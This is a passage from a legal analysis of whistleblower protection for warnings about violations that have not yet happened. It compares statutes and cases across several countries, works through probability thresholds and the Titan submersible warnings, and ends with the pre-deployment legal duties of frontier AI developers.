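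Federal civil servants can refuse an order that "would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". Congress added "rule, or regulation" in 2017. A year earlier, the Federal Circuit had ruled against Timothy Rainey, a State Department official who had refused to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor. Rainey relied on procurement regulations, but the court held that "law" meant only a statute.

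Protection under this clause depends on what the order requires the employee herself to do. Suppose Robena Reid had refused to write the documents justifying a contract without competition. The agency could have replied that writing them was legal, even if awarding the contract might not be. Her report about the coming award would then have been easier to protect than her refusal to help prepare it. This argument is weaker against the bookkeeper, because the False Claims Act separately prohibits making a false record to support a false claim.

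### Britain, Ireland and the European Union

British law covers past, present and future violations in the same sentence. Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who discloses information that, in her reasonable belief, tends to show that an offence "has been committed, is being committed or is likely to be committed". It repeats the pattern for failures to comply with a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health or safety, and damage to the environment. Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in 2025.

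The section also covers information about any of these that someone "is likely to" conceal deliberately. In Britain, complaining about concealment that had not yet happened would not have counted against Mark Livingston, though he would still have had to show that it was likely.

The word "likely" can cover a false invoice due in December as well as one due on Friday, and accidental violations as well as planned ones. The worker must also reasonably believe that she is making the disclosure in the public interest. A report of a false bill to the government should meet that requirement easily. A bank that has approved a pay cut seems likely to underpay, but Matthew Wilk's complaint about his own commission might not have met the public interest requirement.

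Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 uses nearly the same words, but instead of a public interest test it excludes obligations under the worker's own contract. That exclusion would also cause difficulties for a claim like Wilk's. One item on the Irish list covers conduct by a public body that "is" oppressive, discriminatory or grossly negligent, or amounts to gross mismanagement, but does not add "is likely to be". A warning that a department is about to mismanage a project badly would therefore have to fit another item, such as the likely misuse of public money.

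The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers sets a minimum that member states must put into their own law. Under Article 5(2), the information it protects includes reasonable suspicions about "actual or potential breaches, which occurred or are very likely to occur". The reason, given in Recital 43 of the directive's explanatory preamble, is that preventing breaches effectively requires protecting people who reveal ones that "have not yet materialised". The same recital excludes unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay.

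The directive's "very likely" appears to be a stricter test than the "likely" in British and Irish law. Ireland kept "likely" when it amended its act in 2022 to comply with the directive, and applied it to breaches of EU law as well. The directive allows this because member states may give more protection than it requires.

Germany's 2023 act uses the stricter phrase, covering well-founded suspicions about breaches that have already occurred or are "very likely" (*sehr wahrscheinlich*) to occur, along with attempts to hide them. But the act covers more subjects than the directive, which is limited to breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as public procurement and product safety, and fraud against the EU's own budget. A false invoice to a national ministry under a small domestic contract might fall outside the directive, but the German act covers criminal offences generally, including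 fraud. A German employee who reports the manager's firm decision from Tuesday would therefore have a good case, while one who reports Monday's remark would struggle to show that a breach was very likely.

### Japan and Canada

Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports that a listed offence has occurred or is "about to" occur. The Japanese phrase, *masa ni shōjiyō to shite iru*, is closer to "just about to". It fits a report on Thursday night about Friday's invoice better than one about an invoice due in December. The offence must also come from one of the several hundred statutes the act covers, including the Penal Code, which punishes fraud.

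A 2025 amendment, in force since December 1, 2026, kept those words but strengthened the protection. If an employer dismisses or disciplines a worker within a year of her report, courts now presume that the report was the reason. Managers who retaliate in this way face up to six months in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen, and companies face a fine of up to 30 million yen. The amendment also extended the act to freelancers.

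Canada's Public Servants Disclosure Protection Act lets federal public servants report information that they believe "could show" that a wrongdoing "has been committed or is about to be committed". They can also report being asked to commit one. The act lists knowingly directing a person to commit a wrongdoing as a wrongdoing in its own right. If a manager in a federal department ordered a clerk to approve a false invoice, the clerk could report the order as something that had already happened, without having to show that the approval was imminent.

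A clerk at a private company has less protection. Section 425.1 of Canada's Criminal Code makes it an offence for any employer to punish an employee for giving law enforcement information about a crime by the employer. But the section refers to an offence that the employee believes "has been or is being committed", and does not mention one that is about to be committed.

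## How probable and how near must the violation be?

Some laws that cover future violations require the violation to be probable ("likely", "very likely"), and others require it to be near in time ("imminent", "about to occur"). Judges often use the words together, perhaps because events in the near future are usually easier to predict, but the two tests can give opposite results.

A violation can be almost certain but distant, as when a factory has contracted to burn a fuel that becomes illegal in two years and has no means of switching to another. It can also be near but doubtful. Suppose a company's directors will vote tomorrow morning on whether to send investors a false statement by noon, and an employee who has spoken to most of them puts the chance that they will approve it at 40 per cent.

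If each law covered the subject matter, its wording would probably give these results:

| Wording | Does it cover the factory's fuel? | Does it cover the directors' vote? |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" (Britain and Ireland) | Yes | No |
| "Very likely" (EU directive) | Yes | No |
| "Will violate" (Arizona) | Yes | Probably not |
| "Imminent" (US civil servants) | Probably not | Uncertain |
| A "possible violation" that is "about to occur" (SEC rule) | Probably not | Probably |

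### What "likely" means in Britain

The clearest definition of "likely" comes from a case about a consultant named Kraus, decided by the Employment Appeal Tribunal, which hears appeals from employment tribunals in Great Britain. The firm Penna had hired Kraus to help a client, Syltone, with a reorganisation and redundancies. Kraus advised a Syltone director that the proposed redundancies could breach employment law and expose the company to unfair dismissal claims. Syltone soon ended his work on the project, citing his appearance, demeanour and lack of enthusiasm for it.

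The appeal tribunal ruled against Kraus in November 2003. Under the ruling, as Edwards summarises it in *Public interest disclosures*, a breach is "likely" only if it is more than a possibility or a risk. The tribunal's own phrase was "more probable than not". Redundancies can be lawful or unlawful, and at that early stage nobody could say which Syltone's would be. Kraus had warned only that the plan *could* break the law, and the tribunal concluded that he himself did not think a breach was more probable than not.

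The tribunal's second ruling proved more controversial. According to the extract in *Kraus v Penna Plc and Another*, a worker could rely on a reasonable belief about the facts, but not about whether a legal duty existed. A worker who wrongly believed the employer had a legal duty was not protected, even if the mistake was reasonable.

A lecturer named Babula lost under that ruling until his case reached the Court of Appeal. In 2004 his students told him that their previous lecturer had used business classes to teach religion, and had told Muslim students he wished an attack like that of September 11 would happen in London. Babula, an American citizen, contacted the CIA and the FBI and told the college he had. He later claimed he had reasonably believed that the other lecturer had incited racial hatred and was likely to do so again. The employment tribunal decided that the remarks could at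 worst have incited religious hatred, which was not yet an offence. It struck out his claim because it considered itself bound by *Kraus*.

The Court of Appeal overturned that part of *Kraus* in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). A worker need only reasonably believe that the offence or legal duty exists (Barnett, 2007, *whistleblowing kraus v penna*). Lord Justice Wall thought it unrealistic to expect people on a factory floor to know the criminal law in detail.

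*Babula* did not change the meaning of "likely". Wall wrote that a worker must at least reasonably believe that her information tends to show that an offence is likely. Under British law, a worker can therefore be protected despite a reasonable mistake about what the law prohibits, but a worker who predicts a breach must still believe that her information points to more than a risk.

The words "tends to show" make the test easier to satisfy. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Twist DX Ltd and Others v Dr Niall Armes* calls them a lower hurdle than "shows". *Dr Y A Soh v Imperial College of Science Technology and Medicine*, another judgment of that tribunal, concerned a lecturer who had reported that students said a colleague told them what would be in an exam. The judgment records that the first tribunal rejected her whistleblowing claim because it found that she did not believe the colleague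 was undermining the exam system. According to *tending to show*, a summary by the law firm Thompsons, the appeal tribunal held that she needed only a reasonable belief that her information tended to show this.

Soh's report concerned the past, but the same reasoning might help an employee who predicts a violation. Suppose she finds a draft of a false statement to investors. She may expect her managers to decide against sending it, and still reasonably believe that the draft tends to show that they are likely to send it. Kraus had no comparable document, only a proposal that Syltone could have carried out legally.

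### What "very likely" adds

The EU's whistleblower directive does not define "very likely". The Court of Justice of the European Union does not appear to have interpreted the phrase, and no official guidance appears to give a percentage for it. The word "very" presumably raises the threshold above an even chance, but the threshold could be 70 per cent or 90 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90 per cent, though nothing suggests that the directive's drafters had that scale in mind.

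The meaning of "likely" can vary with its purpose, even within the same British act. An employee who says she lost her job for whistleblowing can ask for interim relief, an order that normally keeps her wages coming until the trial. The tribunal grants it if she is "likely" to win. Here, "likely" means significantly more than "more likely than not", according to the Employment Tribunal's *Mrs G Wilson v Diageo Scotland Limited*, and tribunals ask whether she has "a pretty good chance" of winning. A higher threshold makes sense because the employer must pay before the claim has been proved.

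A European court would have to consider the directive's aim of preventing breaches, which favours a fairly low threshold because a warning is most useful while the outcome is still open. But the drafters chose "very likely" over "likely", and a court could not ignore that. The directive does soften the test by protecting "reasonable suspicions" about such breaches, because someone can suspect that a breach is very likely on less evidence than she would need to be sure of it.

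### "Imminent" and "likely" in American cases

American judges have not put a percentage on "likely" or a number of days on "imminent". The Merit Systems Protection Board's older phrase for federal employees, "real and immediate", covers both probability and timing, since a threat can be real without being immediate. When the Federal Circuit adopted the board's reasoning in Robena Reid's case, it used the word "imminent", which on its face concerns only time. In *Sylvester*, the Labor Department's review board protected an employee who reasonably believes that a violation is likely and about to happen.

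The results depend heavily on how the employee learned of the expected violation. In the case of the rumoured closure of a government centre, the Federal Circuit found no imminent violation, and the employee lost. Reid, whose claim survived, said the budget director had told her to prepare the paperwork for an improper contract. An instruction from the person running the project is better evidence than a rumour, both that something will happen and that it will happen soon.

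The principal accounting officer of Doral Financial, in Puerto Rico, had good evidence of what the company would do, but less about when. He wrote to its audit committee that the company would fail to report its finances accurately in the coming quarters. He based this on remarks and events he had witnessed. According to the Department of Labor summary of the 2014 ruling, the judge gave weight to his position because he was responsible for the financial statements and would have come under suspicion at once if they were wrong. The judge thought he had described essentially a plan to "cook the books".

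That ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the officer only had to allege these facts, and the judge asked whether a violation was likely. The officer might have had more difficulty under a strict test of imminence, because a company reports its results only every three months and he was warning about more than one quarter. A federal civil servant with the same evidence about her agency's accounts would probably be wise to name the first report she expects to be false and its due date.

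In another case from 2014, Gibney, an employee of Evolution Marketing Research, alleged that the company planned to bill a publicly traded client fraudulently. He lost because the court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not cover fraud committed against a public company if the fraud had no connection with the company's shareholders. The court did not rule against him because the billing was only planned or might never happen, so the case is poor evidence of how courts apply the test of likelihood.

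### Dangers to health and safety

An employee who relies on a danger clause does not have to predict a violation, but she still has to address how likely the harm is and how soon it might occur, because nearly any decision could hurt somebody eventually.

Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which guards national parks and monuments. In 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too little money, and described how the shortage affected its work. The Interior Department removed her in July 2004, partly for discussing security and the budget in public. The Merit Systems Protection Board treated her statements as a policy disagreement, which it would protect only if no reasonable person could have defended the policy.

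The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008) held that the board had used the wrong test. That standard applies to reports of gross mismanagement, whereas Congress had listed "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately. A policy can be open to debate and still put people in danger. Judge Prost set out factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific enough:

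- How likely the danger is to cause harm. A danger that could do so only in "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.
- When the harm may occur. Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- How serious the consequences would be.

In Prost's scheme, the first two factors show whether the danger is specific, and the third shows whether it is substantial. This approach has no fixed time limit, unlike a statute that requires a violation to be "imminent". A judge could protect a warning about a disaster several years away if the disaster is probable and grave enough. Prost did not say that a catastrophic harm could make up for a very low probability, and her remark about improbable conditions suggests it could not.

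That remark is hard to reconcile with an example she quoted from the Senate's 1978 report on the law. According to the report, the law would protect a nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not a general complaint that the Environmental Protection Agency does too little for the environment. Such a reactor may still be unlikely to melt down in any given year, but the engineer should win because the defect is present now and concerns a particular machine. "Likelihood" therefore cannot mean that the accident must be more probable than not.

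The court sent the case back to the board without deciding whether Chambers had disclosed such a danger. In 2010 the court held that she had, and in 2011 the board ordered her reinstatement. One of her statements was that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway with too few officers. She could point to a place and to harm that had already begun, rather than relying on a general prediction that fewer police would make people less safe.

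British law can protect a worker who reports a danger that will probably not injure anyone. It covers information tending to show that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", so "likely" applies to the danger rather than the injury. A worker who sees a one in ten chance that a boiler will explode can reasonably say that the people beside it are already in danger.

The difference could matter to someone like Niall Armes, whose claim was the subject of the *Twist DX* appeal. Armes said he had warned the new owners of a diagnostics business that a flu test could give false readings, so that some patients would receive the wrong drugs and others no treatment. One of his emails referred to a "Black Swan event", a common phrase for a rare disaster. He said his readers would have understood it to mean something like a product recall after a breach of regulations. Describing the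 event as rare sounds like saying that a breach is unlikely, but the email does not have to predict a recall to be a warning about patients' safety. The employment tribunal refused to strike out his claim before trial.

Under a danger clause, the worker must still explain where the danger comes from. Capeling, a sales manager at a maker of urology products, told her employer that it had no written contracts with some of the contractors who supplied its products to patients, and that this put the patients at risk. She lost in the Employment Appeal Tribunal (*Mrs L Capeling v TFX Group Ltd*, 2026). She had not said how a missing contract could injure anyone, and her employer's standard terms of sale applied anyway, which someone in her job should have known. By contrast, the engineer who complains about the cooling system explains the danger in a few words.

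### A violation that depends on three events

Most predictions of a violation assume that several events will happen, and each added assumption makes the prediction less likely to come true. Mark Livingston's forecast that Wyeth would mislead the FDA failed partly because it rested on several assumptions.

Suppose a company intends to start selling a medical device on March 1, and the law forbids selling it until an independent audit is finished. In January an employee works out that three things must all be true for the company to break the law:

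- The board approves the sale, which she puts at 80 per cent.
- The audit is still unfinished on March 1, at 70 per cent.
- The regulator does not grant an exemption, at 90 per cent.

If the three events are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or 50.4 per cent. Although each event is probable, the combined probability only just meets the British test of "likely" and probably fails the directive's test of "very likely". If "very likely" meant 75 per cent, three such events with equal probabilities would each need a probability of about 91 per cent.

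A small change in any of the figures would reverse the answer. If the chance that the audit is unfinished were 69 per cent, the chance of a violation would fall to 49.7 per cent. The assumption of independence matters even more, because directors will probably ask about the audit before they vote. If they are certain to approve the sale when the audit is finished but only 71 per cent likely to approve it when it is not, the overall chance of approval is still about 80 per cent, but the chance of a violation drops to 45 per cent. If instead the audit is late because managers have already decided to go ahead without it, there might be a 95 per cent chance that the directors approve the sale before the audit is finished. The chance of a violation is then about 60 per cent.

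The employee may be able to leave the exemption out of her estimate. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a case about a teacher who warned that his school's computer network was insecure, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker does not lose protection merely because the employer has a defence that was not immediately apparent to the worker. The tribunal reasoned that making employees evaluate every possible defence before speaking would weaken the law. If this employee has no reason to know that exemptions exist, her estimate is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If she knows that the company has applied for one, she should probably include it.

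Her position improves over time. Once the board approves the sale, the probability of a violation rises to 63 per cent, and if the regulator then refuses an exemption, it rises to 70 per cent. By the last week of February the violation is also near enough that an American judge could call it imminent. In January it was probably neither imminent nor very likely, although she had more time then to persuade the company to wait for the audit.

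### Whose estimate counts?

Most of these laws require that the employee actually and reasonably believed that a violation was likely or imminent. They do not require her to know its true probability, which she rarely does. An employee who reasonably thinks that the board will vote tomorrow can believe that a violation is imminent, even if the directors have postponed the meeting for a year without telling her.

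In *Armes*, the employer argued that a worker cannot reasonably believe that information tends to show a likely breach if the tribunal concludes that it does not. The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected this, because a reasonable belief can be wrong and reasonable people can disagree. In the medical device example, reasonable employees might put the chance of an unfinished audit at 60 to 80 per cent, which would make the probability of a violation 43 to 58 per cent. An employee who honestly estimates 75 per cent for the audit gets 54 per cent overall and should pass the British test, even if the judge would have estimated 65 per cent and got 47.

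Tribunals still make the mistake of deciding for themselves whether an offence was likely. Elena Bibescu, an accountant, told her firm that a contractor who was checking her work had been disqualified from serving as a company director. The employment tribunal found that no offence had occurred or was likely to occur, and rejected her claim to have made a protected disclosure. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner’s* (2026), Lord Fairley held in the Employment Appeal Tribunal that this was a legal error, because the tribunal had given its own opinion and made no finding about what she believed. He ordered a new hearing of her complaint about mistreatment short of dismissal, but left in place the finding that the firm had dismissed her mainly for poor work and for not getting on with the contractor.

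Similarly, an American federal employee's belief does not have to be correct, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010). So it did not matter in Reid's case that the agency later dropped the contract.

An employee can fail this test even if the violation was very likely, either because she did not believe in it herself, which was part of Kraus's difficulty, or because she guessed correctly without good grounds. Her own knowledge can count against her. A 2011 British decision on a doctor's claim compared a layman with a surgeon who both hear that a healthy young man has died in a routine operation. The layman may reasonably suspect a breach of duty, but the surgeon knows the risks and should look at the records first. Likewise, a sales assistant might reasonably rely on office talk that the device's audit is running late, but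 the company's liaison with the auditors could not if she had a letter in her files promising the results by February 10.

British judges have not settled what happens when an employee reaches a reasonable conclusion for a poor reason. In discussing the separate requirement that a disclosure be in the public interest, the Court of Appeal said that a belief can be reasonable on grounds the worker had not thought of at the time. The judge in *Armes* noted that this is hard to reconcile with the surgeon example, where reasonableness depends on what the worker knew, but did not resolve the question.

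Michigan's public-policy claim is stricter because it requires more than a reasonable belief. An employee who objected to the early sale of the device could soundly estimate the probability of a violation at 60 per cent and still lose if the directors testified convincingly that they had always meant to vote no.

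## What is gained and lost by protecting warnings that may not come true?

How likely a violation must be before the law protects a warning about it depends partly on how much harm correct warnings prevent and how much mistaken ones cause. An employee who reports on Wednesday that a false invoice will go out on Friday gives the company two days to stop it. If she waits until the government has paid, someone has to discover the fraud and recover the money. An injury may be impossible to undo. The decisions in *Ward* and *Reid* relied heavily on this advantage of early reports.

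Predictions can be wrong, and other people bear some of the harm when they are. A colleague may come under suspicion for something he would never have done, and managers may spend weeks investigating it. Nobody has good figures on how often such warnings are wrong, partly because preventing a violation also removes the evidence that it would have happened.

### Warnings that prevent the violation

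Employers sometimes argue that an employee who stopped a violation had no violation to report. *Protecting whistleblowers*, an Advocate Magazine article for lawyers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, describes this defence and argues that it conflicts with the act's policy of encouraging internal reports that deter violations.

If courts accept the defence, an employee may be better off when her employer ignores her. If the manager drops the invoice on Thursday and fires her, she has no retaliation claim because no violation ever existed. If he sends the invoice anyway, she can complain again on Friday afternoon, and that second complaint is protected. An employee who understood the rule would wait to complain until the government had received the invoice.

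When an expected violation does not happen, the manager may never have been serious, he may have changed his mind for his own reasons, or the warning may have stopped him. The company's records could look the same in each case, and the manager has a reason to deny that he would have gone through with it. This makes Michigan's public-policy claim, which requires proof of what he would have done, especially hard to win. A reasonable-belief test avoids this problem because it does not require that proof.

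Correct warnings are hard to count because acting on a warning can prevent the violation it predicted. Suppose employees give 100 warnings, 40 of which would come true if nobody acted, and managers act on half of those 40. Only 20 violations follow. A researcher who counted violations would conclude that 80 of the warnings were wrong, when the true number was 60. If managers had acted on all 40, every warning would look like a false alarm. An employee who was mistaken can also claim that her warning prevented a violation, and her employer may be unable to disprove it.

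### Does silence make an employee complicit?

Another argument for protection is that an employee who sees a violation coming and says nothing may share the blame. *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, a philosophy paper, argues that someone who knows a colleague is sexually harassing his students must report it, and becomes morally complicit by staying silent. In that example the harassment is already happening. Someone who only hears of a plan has less reason to be sure a violation will occur, and might reasonably first try to talk the colleague out of it.

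Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that the standard philosophical theory of whistleblowing did not fit real whistleblowers. His alternative, which other philosophers call the complicity theory, bases the duty to speak on the employee's own part in the wrongdoing rather than on her chance of preventing harm. He tested it on the testimony that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, gave to the presidential commission after the 1986 *Challenger* disaster had killed seven astronauts. Boisjoly had also argued against the launch the night before it, but Davis did not use that warning as his test case.

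On this view, the bookkeeper whose manager orders her to enter false hours has a stronger duty to speak than someone in another department who overhears the order, because the fraud depends on her work. The complicity argument therefore mainly supports protecting employees who would have to take part in the plan. For a bystander, it adds little to the argument about preventing harm.

### Loose talk and abandoned plans

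Managers need to be able to discuss options freely, as the court in *Reid* recognised. If any remark could lead to a report, they might stop inviting the cautious colleagues who are most likely to object. But whistleblower laws don't prohibit the discussion, only punishing an employee for reporting it when she reasonably believes that a violation is coming. The need for free discussion is still a good reason not to protect a report of the manager's musing on Monday, but a much weaker reason not to protect a report made after he orders the bookkeeper to draw up the invoice on Wednesday.

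People abandon bad plans on their own, so an early report may bring an investigation on a colleague who would have dropped the idea by the next morning. But some people drop their plans because somebody objected, and an employer that has given up a plan loses little by keeping the employee who warned about it.

How far this objection still holds depends on who receives the report. If the employee tells her manager or the compliance office about a plan that would never have been carried out, the result may be an awkward conversation. A report to the police could damage an innocent colleague's reputation. This suggests protecting uncertain warnings more readily inside the company than outside it. British law similarly sets stricter conditions for disclosures to the press than for those to an employer. Michigan's act and Dodd-Frank have the opposite effect, because they protect an employee only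 if she reports to a public body or the SEC, respectively, even if she would rather check her suspicion with a manager first.

The law already protects reasonable mistakes about the past. An employee who predicts a violation can be wrong even when she has every fact right, because the manager may change his mind. The reasonable-belief test excludes careless predictions, but many careful ones will also turn out to be wrong. This drawback of protecting warnings has to be weighed against the violations they prevent.

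### Employees who expect to be fired

An employee who expects to lose her job could report a manager's loose remark as a plan to break the law, then blame her dismissal on the report. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) tested a version of this worry in a laboratory experiment. Participants played employers who could commit misconduct, employees who could report it, and prosecutors who could investigate. Some employees were unproductive, so their employers stood to gain by dismissing them.

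One study compared several rules, including no protection, protection from dismissal for any employee who filed a report, and protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Employees were more willing to report misconduct whenever protection was available. But when a report alone was enough, unfounded reports made prosecutors less responsive, and employers committed no less misconduct than they did without protection. When the misconduct had to be confirmed, there were far fewer unfounded reports and less misconduct.

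These results support the objection, but the experiment left out the two limits that real laws place on protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues assumed that every report met the reasonable-belief standard, and employers in their experiment could not dismiss a protected employee at all. Real laws also require proof that the report led to the dismissal, so an employer that had decided to dismiss an employee for poor work, and recorded that decision before she spoke, should usually win.

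The objection is still partly right, because the filters work slowly, and an employer may pay to settle a weak claim rather than spend years defending against it. The problem may be worse for predictions than for reports of past violations. An investigator can check an allegation about last month's invoices against the invoices themselves, but an allegation that a manager announced a plan may come down to one person's word against another's, as it did when Barbara Pace's colleague denied ever discussing a stove.

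Lawmakers also cannot adopt the experiment's stricter rule unchanged, because an investigator cannot confirm a violation that has not happened, and a successful warning prevents it from happening. A court could instead look for evidence of the plan, such as a draft or a written instruction. That would exclude some invented claims, but it would also leave some honest employees unprotected because they heard about the plan only in conversation.

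The experiment concerned misconduct that had already occurred. There is little research on reports of anticipated wrongdoing, and no study appears to have measured how often such warnings are right or how many false ones protection encourages.

Ali's *Filling in the Gap* (2026) discusses dangerous conduct that is not itself illegal, such as having too few nurses on a ward. In most places, only the negligence that results from understaffing is grounds for legal action, so a nurse who reports the understaffing is in effect predicting a violation. California requires minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, so understaffing there is itself a violation. Legislatures can therefore sometimes prohibit the dangerous conduct itself, so that employees who report it don't have to predict a violation.

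### One warning in eleven

A simple calculation shows how the costs and benefits fit together. Suppose that preventing a violation is worth ten times as much as a false alarm costs, and let p be the share of warnings that would have come true. Protection pays if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If 10 of 100 warnings would have come true, preventing those violations is worth 100 units and the 90 false alarms do 90 units of harm. If only 9 would have come true, the benefit is 90 units and the harm is 91.

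The tenfold ratio is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that managers act on every correct warning, which they often do not. If they ignore some, and an ignored warning brings no benefit and no cost, a larger share of warnings has to be right. The table gives the break-even share:

| Value of preventing a violation | Managers act on every correct warning | They act on half | They act on one in five |
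|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the cost of a false alarm | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 times the cost | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| 10 times | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 100 times | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The calculation should also count only the warnings that protection adds, because some employees would speak without it. Suppose that employees give 20 warnings without protection, 10 of them correct, and 100 with protection, 16 of them correct. Protection has then added 80 warnings, of which only 6, or 7.5 per cent, are correct. With the tenfold ratio, those extra warnings do slightly more harm than good, even though the overall share of 16 per cent looks high enough. Protection might still be justified out of fairness to the employees who would have spoken anyway, which the calculation leaves out.

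Each false alarm may also do more harm as the number of alarms rises. If managers receive so many that they stop taking warnings seriously, as the prosecutors in the experiment began to do, they will ignore some of the correct ones too. This matters most for catastrophic harms. If preventing a disaster did 1,000 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, one correct warning would in theory offset 1,000 false alarms, but few companies could properly investigate that many warnings.

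By this calculation, some legal tests seem strict. The British requirement that a violation be more probable than not would match the break-even point only if a false alarm did as much harm as preventing a violation did good. If the EU's "very likely" means 75 per cent, a false alarm would have to do three times as much harm as prevention did good. Legislators may have reasons for caution, since employees may overestimate the chance that they are right. But suppose that employees who put the chance of a violation at 60 per cent are right only 20 per cent of the time. With the tenfold ratio, protecting their warnings would still do more good than harm, provided that managers acted on at least half of the correct ones.

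### The warnings about the *Titan* submersible

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in the *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. On June 18, 2023, the *Titan* imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush. Five years earlier, OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he raised concerns about the vessel's safety. The official American account is the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

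Lochridge inspected the submersible while OceanGate prepared for its first *Titanic* expedition. On January 18, 2018, he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and said nobody should use the vessel in the coming trials until the company had dealt with them. The next day, at a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, he argued for more testing of the hull. Rush said Lochridge's idea of the correct approach was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. OceanGate fired Lochridge on January 23, in a letter that described the two men as at an impasse over the hull.

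On February 6 he complained to OSHA under the Seaman's Protection Act, which prohibits retaliation against maritime workers who report safety problems. He was especially concerned about Rush's plan to test the hull by taking people to the depth of the *Titanic*. The first dive with people aboard, six days later, went down only three metres.

OSHA's investigator had a backlog of cases and never started the investigation. He emailed the Coast Guard about the complaint on February 26, but wrote to someone who no longer handled such cases, and according to a later forensic search, the email never arrived. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, partly for sharing confidential information with OSHA. He withdrew his complaint on December 13, saying he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end. The day before, Rush had taken the *Titan* down alone to 3,939 metres. In April 2019 he took three other people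 to 3,760 metres, and one of them later testified to hearing noises like gunshots from the hull. A pilot found a crack in the hull the following month, and OceanGate took it out of service.

The Coast Guard's investigators called the handling of the complaint a "missed opportunity" for the government to intervene early, which they thought might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its *Titanic* expeditions. *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), a U.S. Coast Guard press release, listed an ineffective whistleblower process among the factors in the disaster. OSHA now sends all complaints under the act to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that duty staff monitor, and the investigators recommended a formal agreement between the two agencies.

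Lochridge's warning was specific, and he gave it while there was still time to test the hull without anyone inside. His case also shows that protection depends on more than a statute's wording, since a clause covering future violations would not have helped him if OSHA still had not investigated his complaint.

It is much less clear that acting on his complaint would have saved the five people who died. He inspected an earlier hull than the one that imploded, which OceanGate built in 2021. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026), the company never checked whether the *Titan*'s carbon-fibre cylinder was as strong as its designers had assumed, and damage probably built up with each dive. Lochridge had also complained about inadequate testing, but he could not have known about defects in a hull that did not yet exist. OSHA's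 investigation would also have been about his dismissal, so the Coast Guard would probably have had to act to stop the dives. No agency decided whether his complaint was valid.

The case also cannot show how often such warnings are right. It became famous because people died, and a similar warning about a submersible that dived safely would have attracted little attention.

Another OceanGate employee, a Coast Guard reservist, gave a warning closer to a report of a future violation. In 2017 the reservist told Rush that the planned *Titanic* dives would be illegal because the submersible would be carrying passengers for hire in breach of Coast Guard rules. The reservist testified that Rush said he would register the *Titan* in the Bahamas and operate in international waters, and that he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard confronted him. OceanGate never registered the vessel anywhere,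 and it began taking paying customers to the *Titanic* in 2021. The investigators said they would have recommended enforcement proceedings over the missing passenger certificate if the company had still been in business. The prediction seems to have been correct, but in 2017 the expeditions were at least a year away, so a court that required an imminent violation might not have protected the warning.

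## Which laws can an AI developer break before a model is deployed?

An early warning about an AI model can concern a present or a future violation, depending on when the developer's legal duties begin. An employee may be convinced in July that her company will release a dangerous model in October. If the company has already missed a filing deadline or skipped a legally required safety test, she can report an existing violation; otherwise, she can only report one she expects.

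Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

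The state laws mainly require a company to publish its safety plans and follow them, file documents, report incidents and tell the truth about risks. They do not prohibit it from training or releasing a dangerous model. New York's legislature passed a version in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text, which the governor signed on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), left the ban out. An employee who expects a dangerous release therefore has to find some other duty that the company has broken or will break, or rely on a danger clause.

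### One model from plan to release

Whether the laws apply depends on how much computation a company uses to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the three states and 10^25 in the EU. A model below the state threshold falls outside the state definitions, however capable it is.

Suppose a company is planning its first model above both thresholds and intends to sell it in America and Europe. It has offices in all three states and annual revenue above $500 million, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under the state laws once it starts training. The training run will use 2 × 10^26 operations spread evenly over 100 days, so it will pass the European threshold after five days and the American one after 50.

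| Stage | Date in 2027 | Duties the company can start to break |
|---|---|---|
| Managers approve the plan | February 1 | Notice to the European Commission, due by February 15 |
| Training begins | April 1 | Filings in New York and Illinois; a safety framework in California and New York; incident reports and truthful statements in all three states |
| Staff start using the model | July 15 | Summaries of internal risk assessments in all three states |
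| Outside experts test it | September 1 | No new state duty |
| Deployment | October 1 | A public transparency report in all three states |

### The notice to the European Commission

The earliest duty comes from Article 52 of the AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the act's test for "systemic risk", or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the test. According to its preamble, companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

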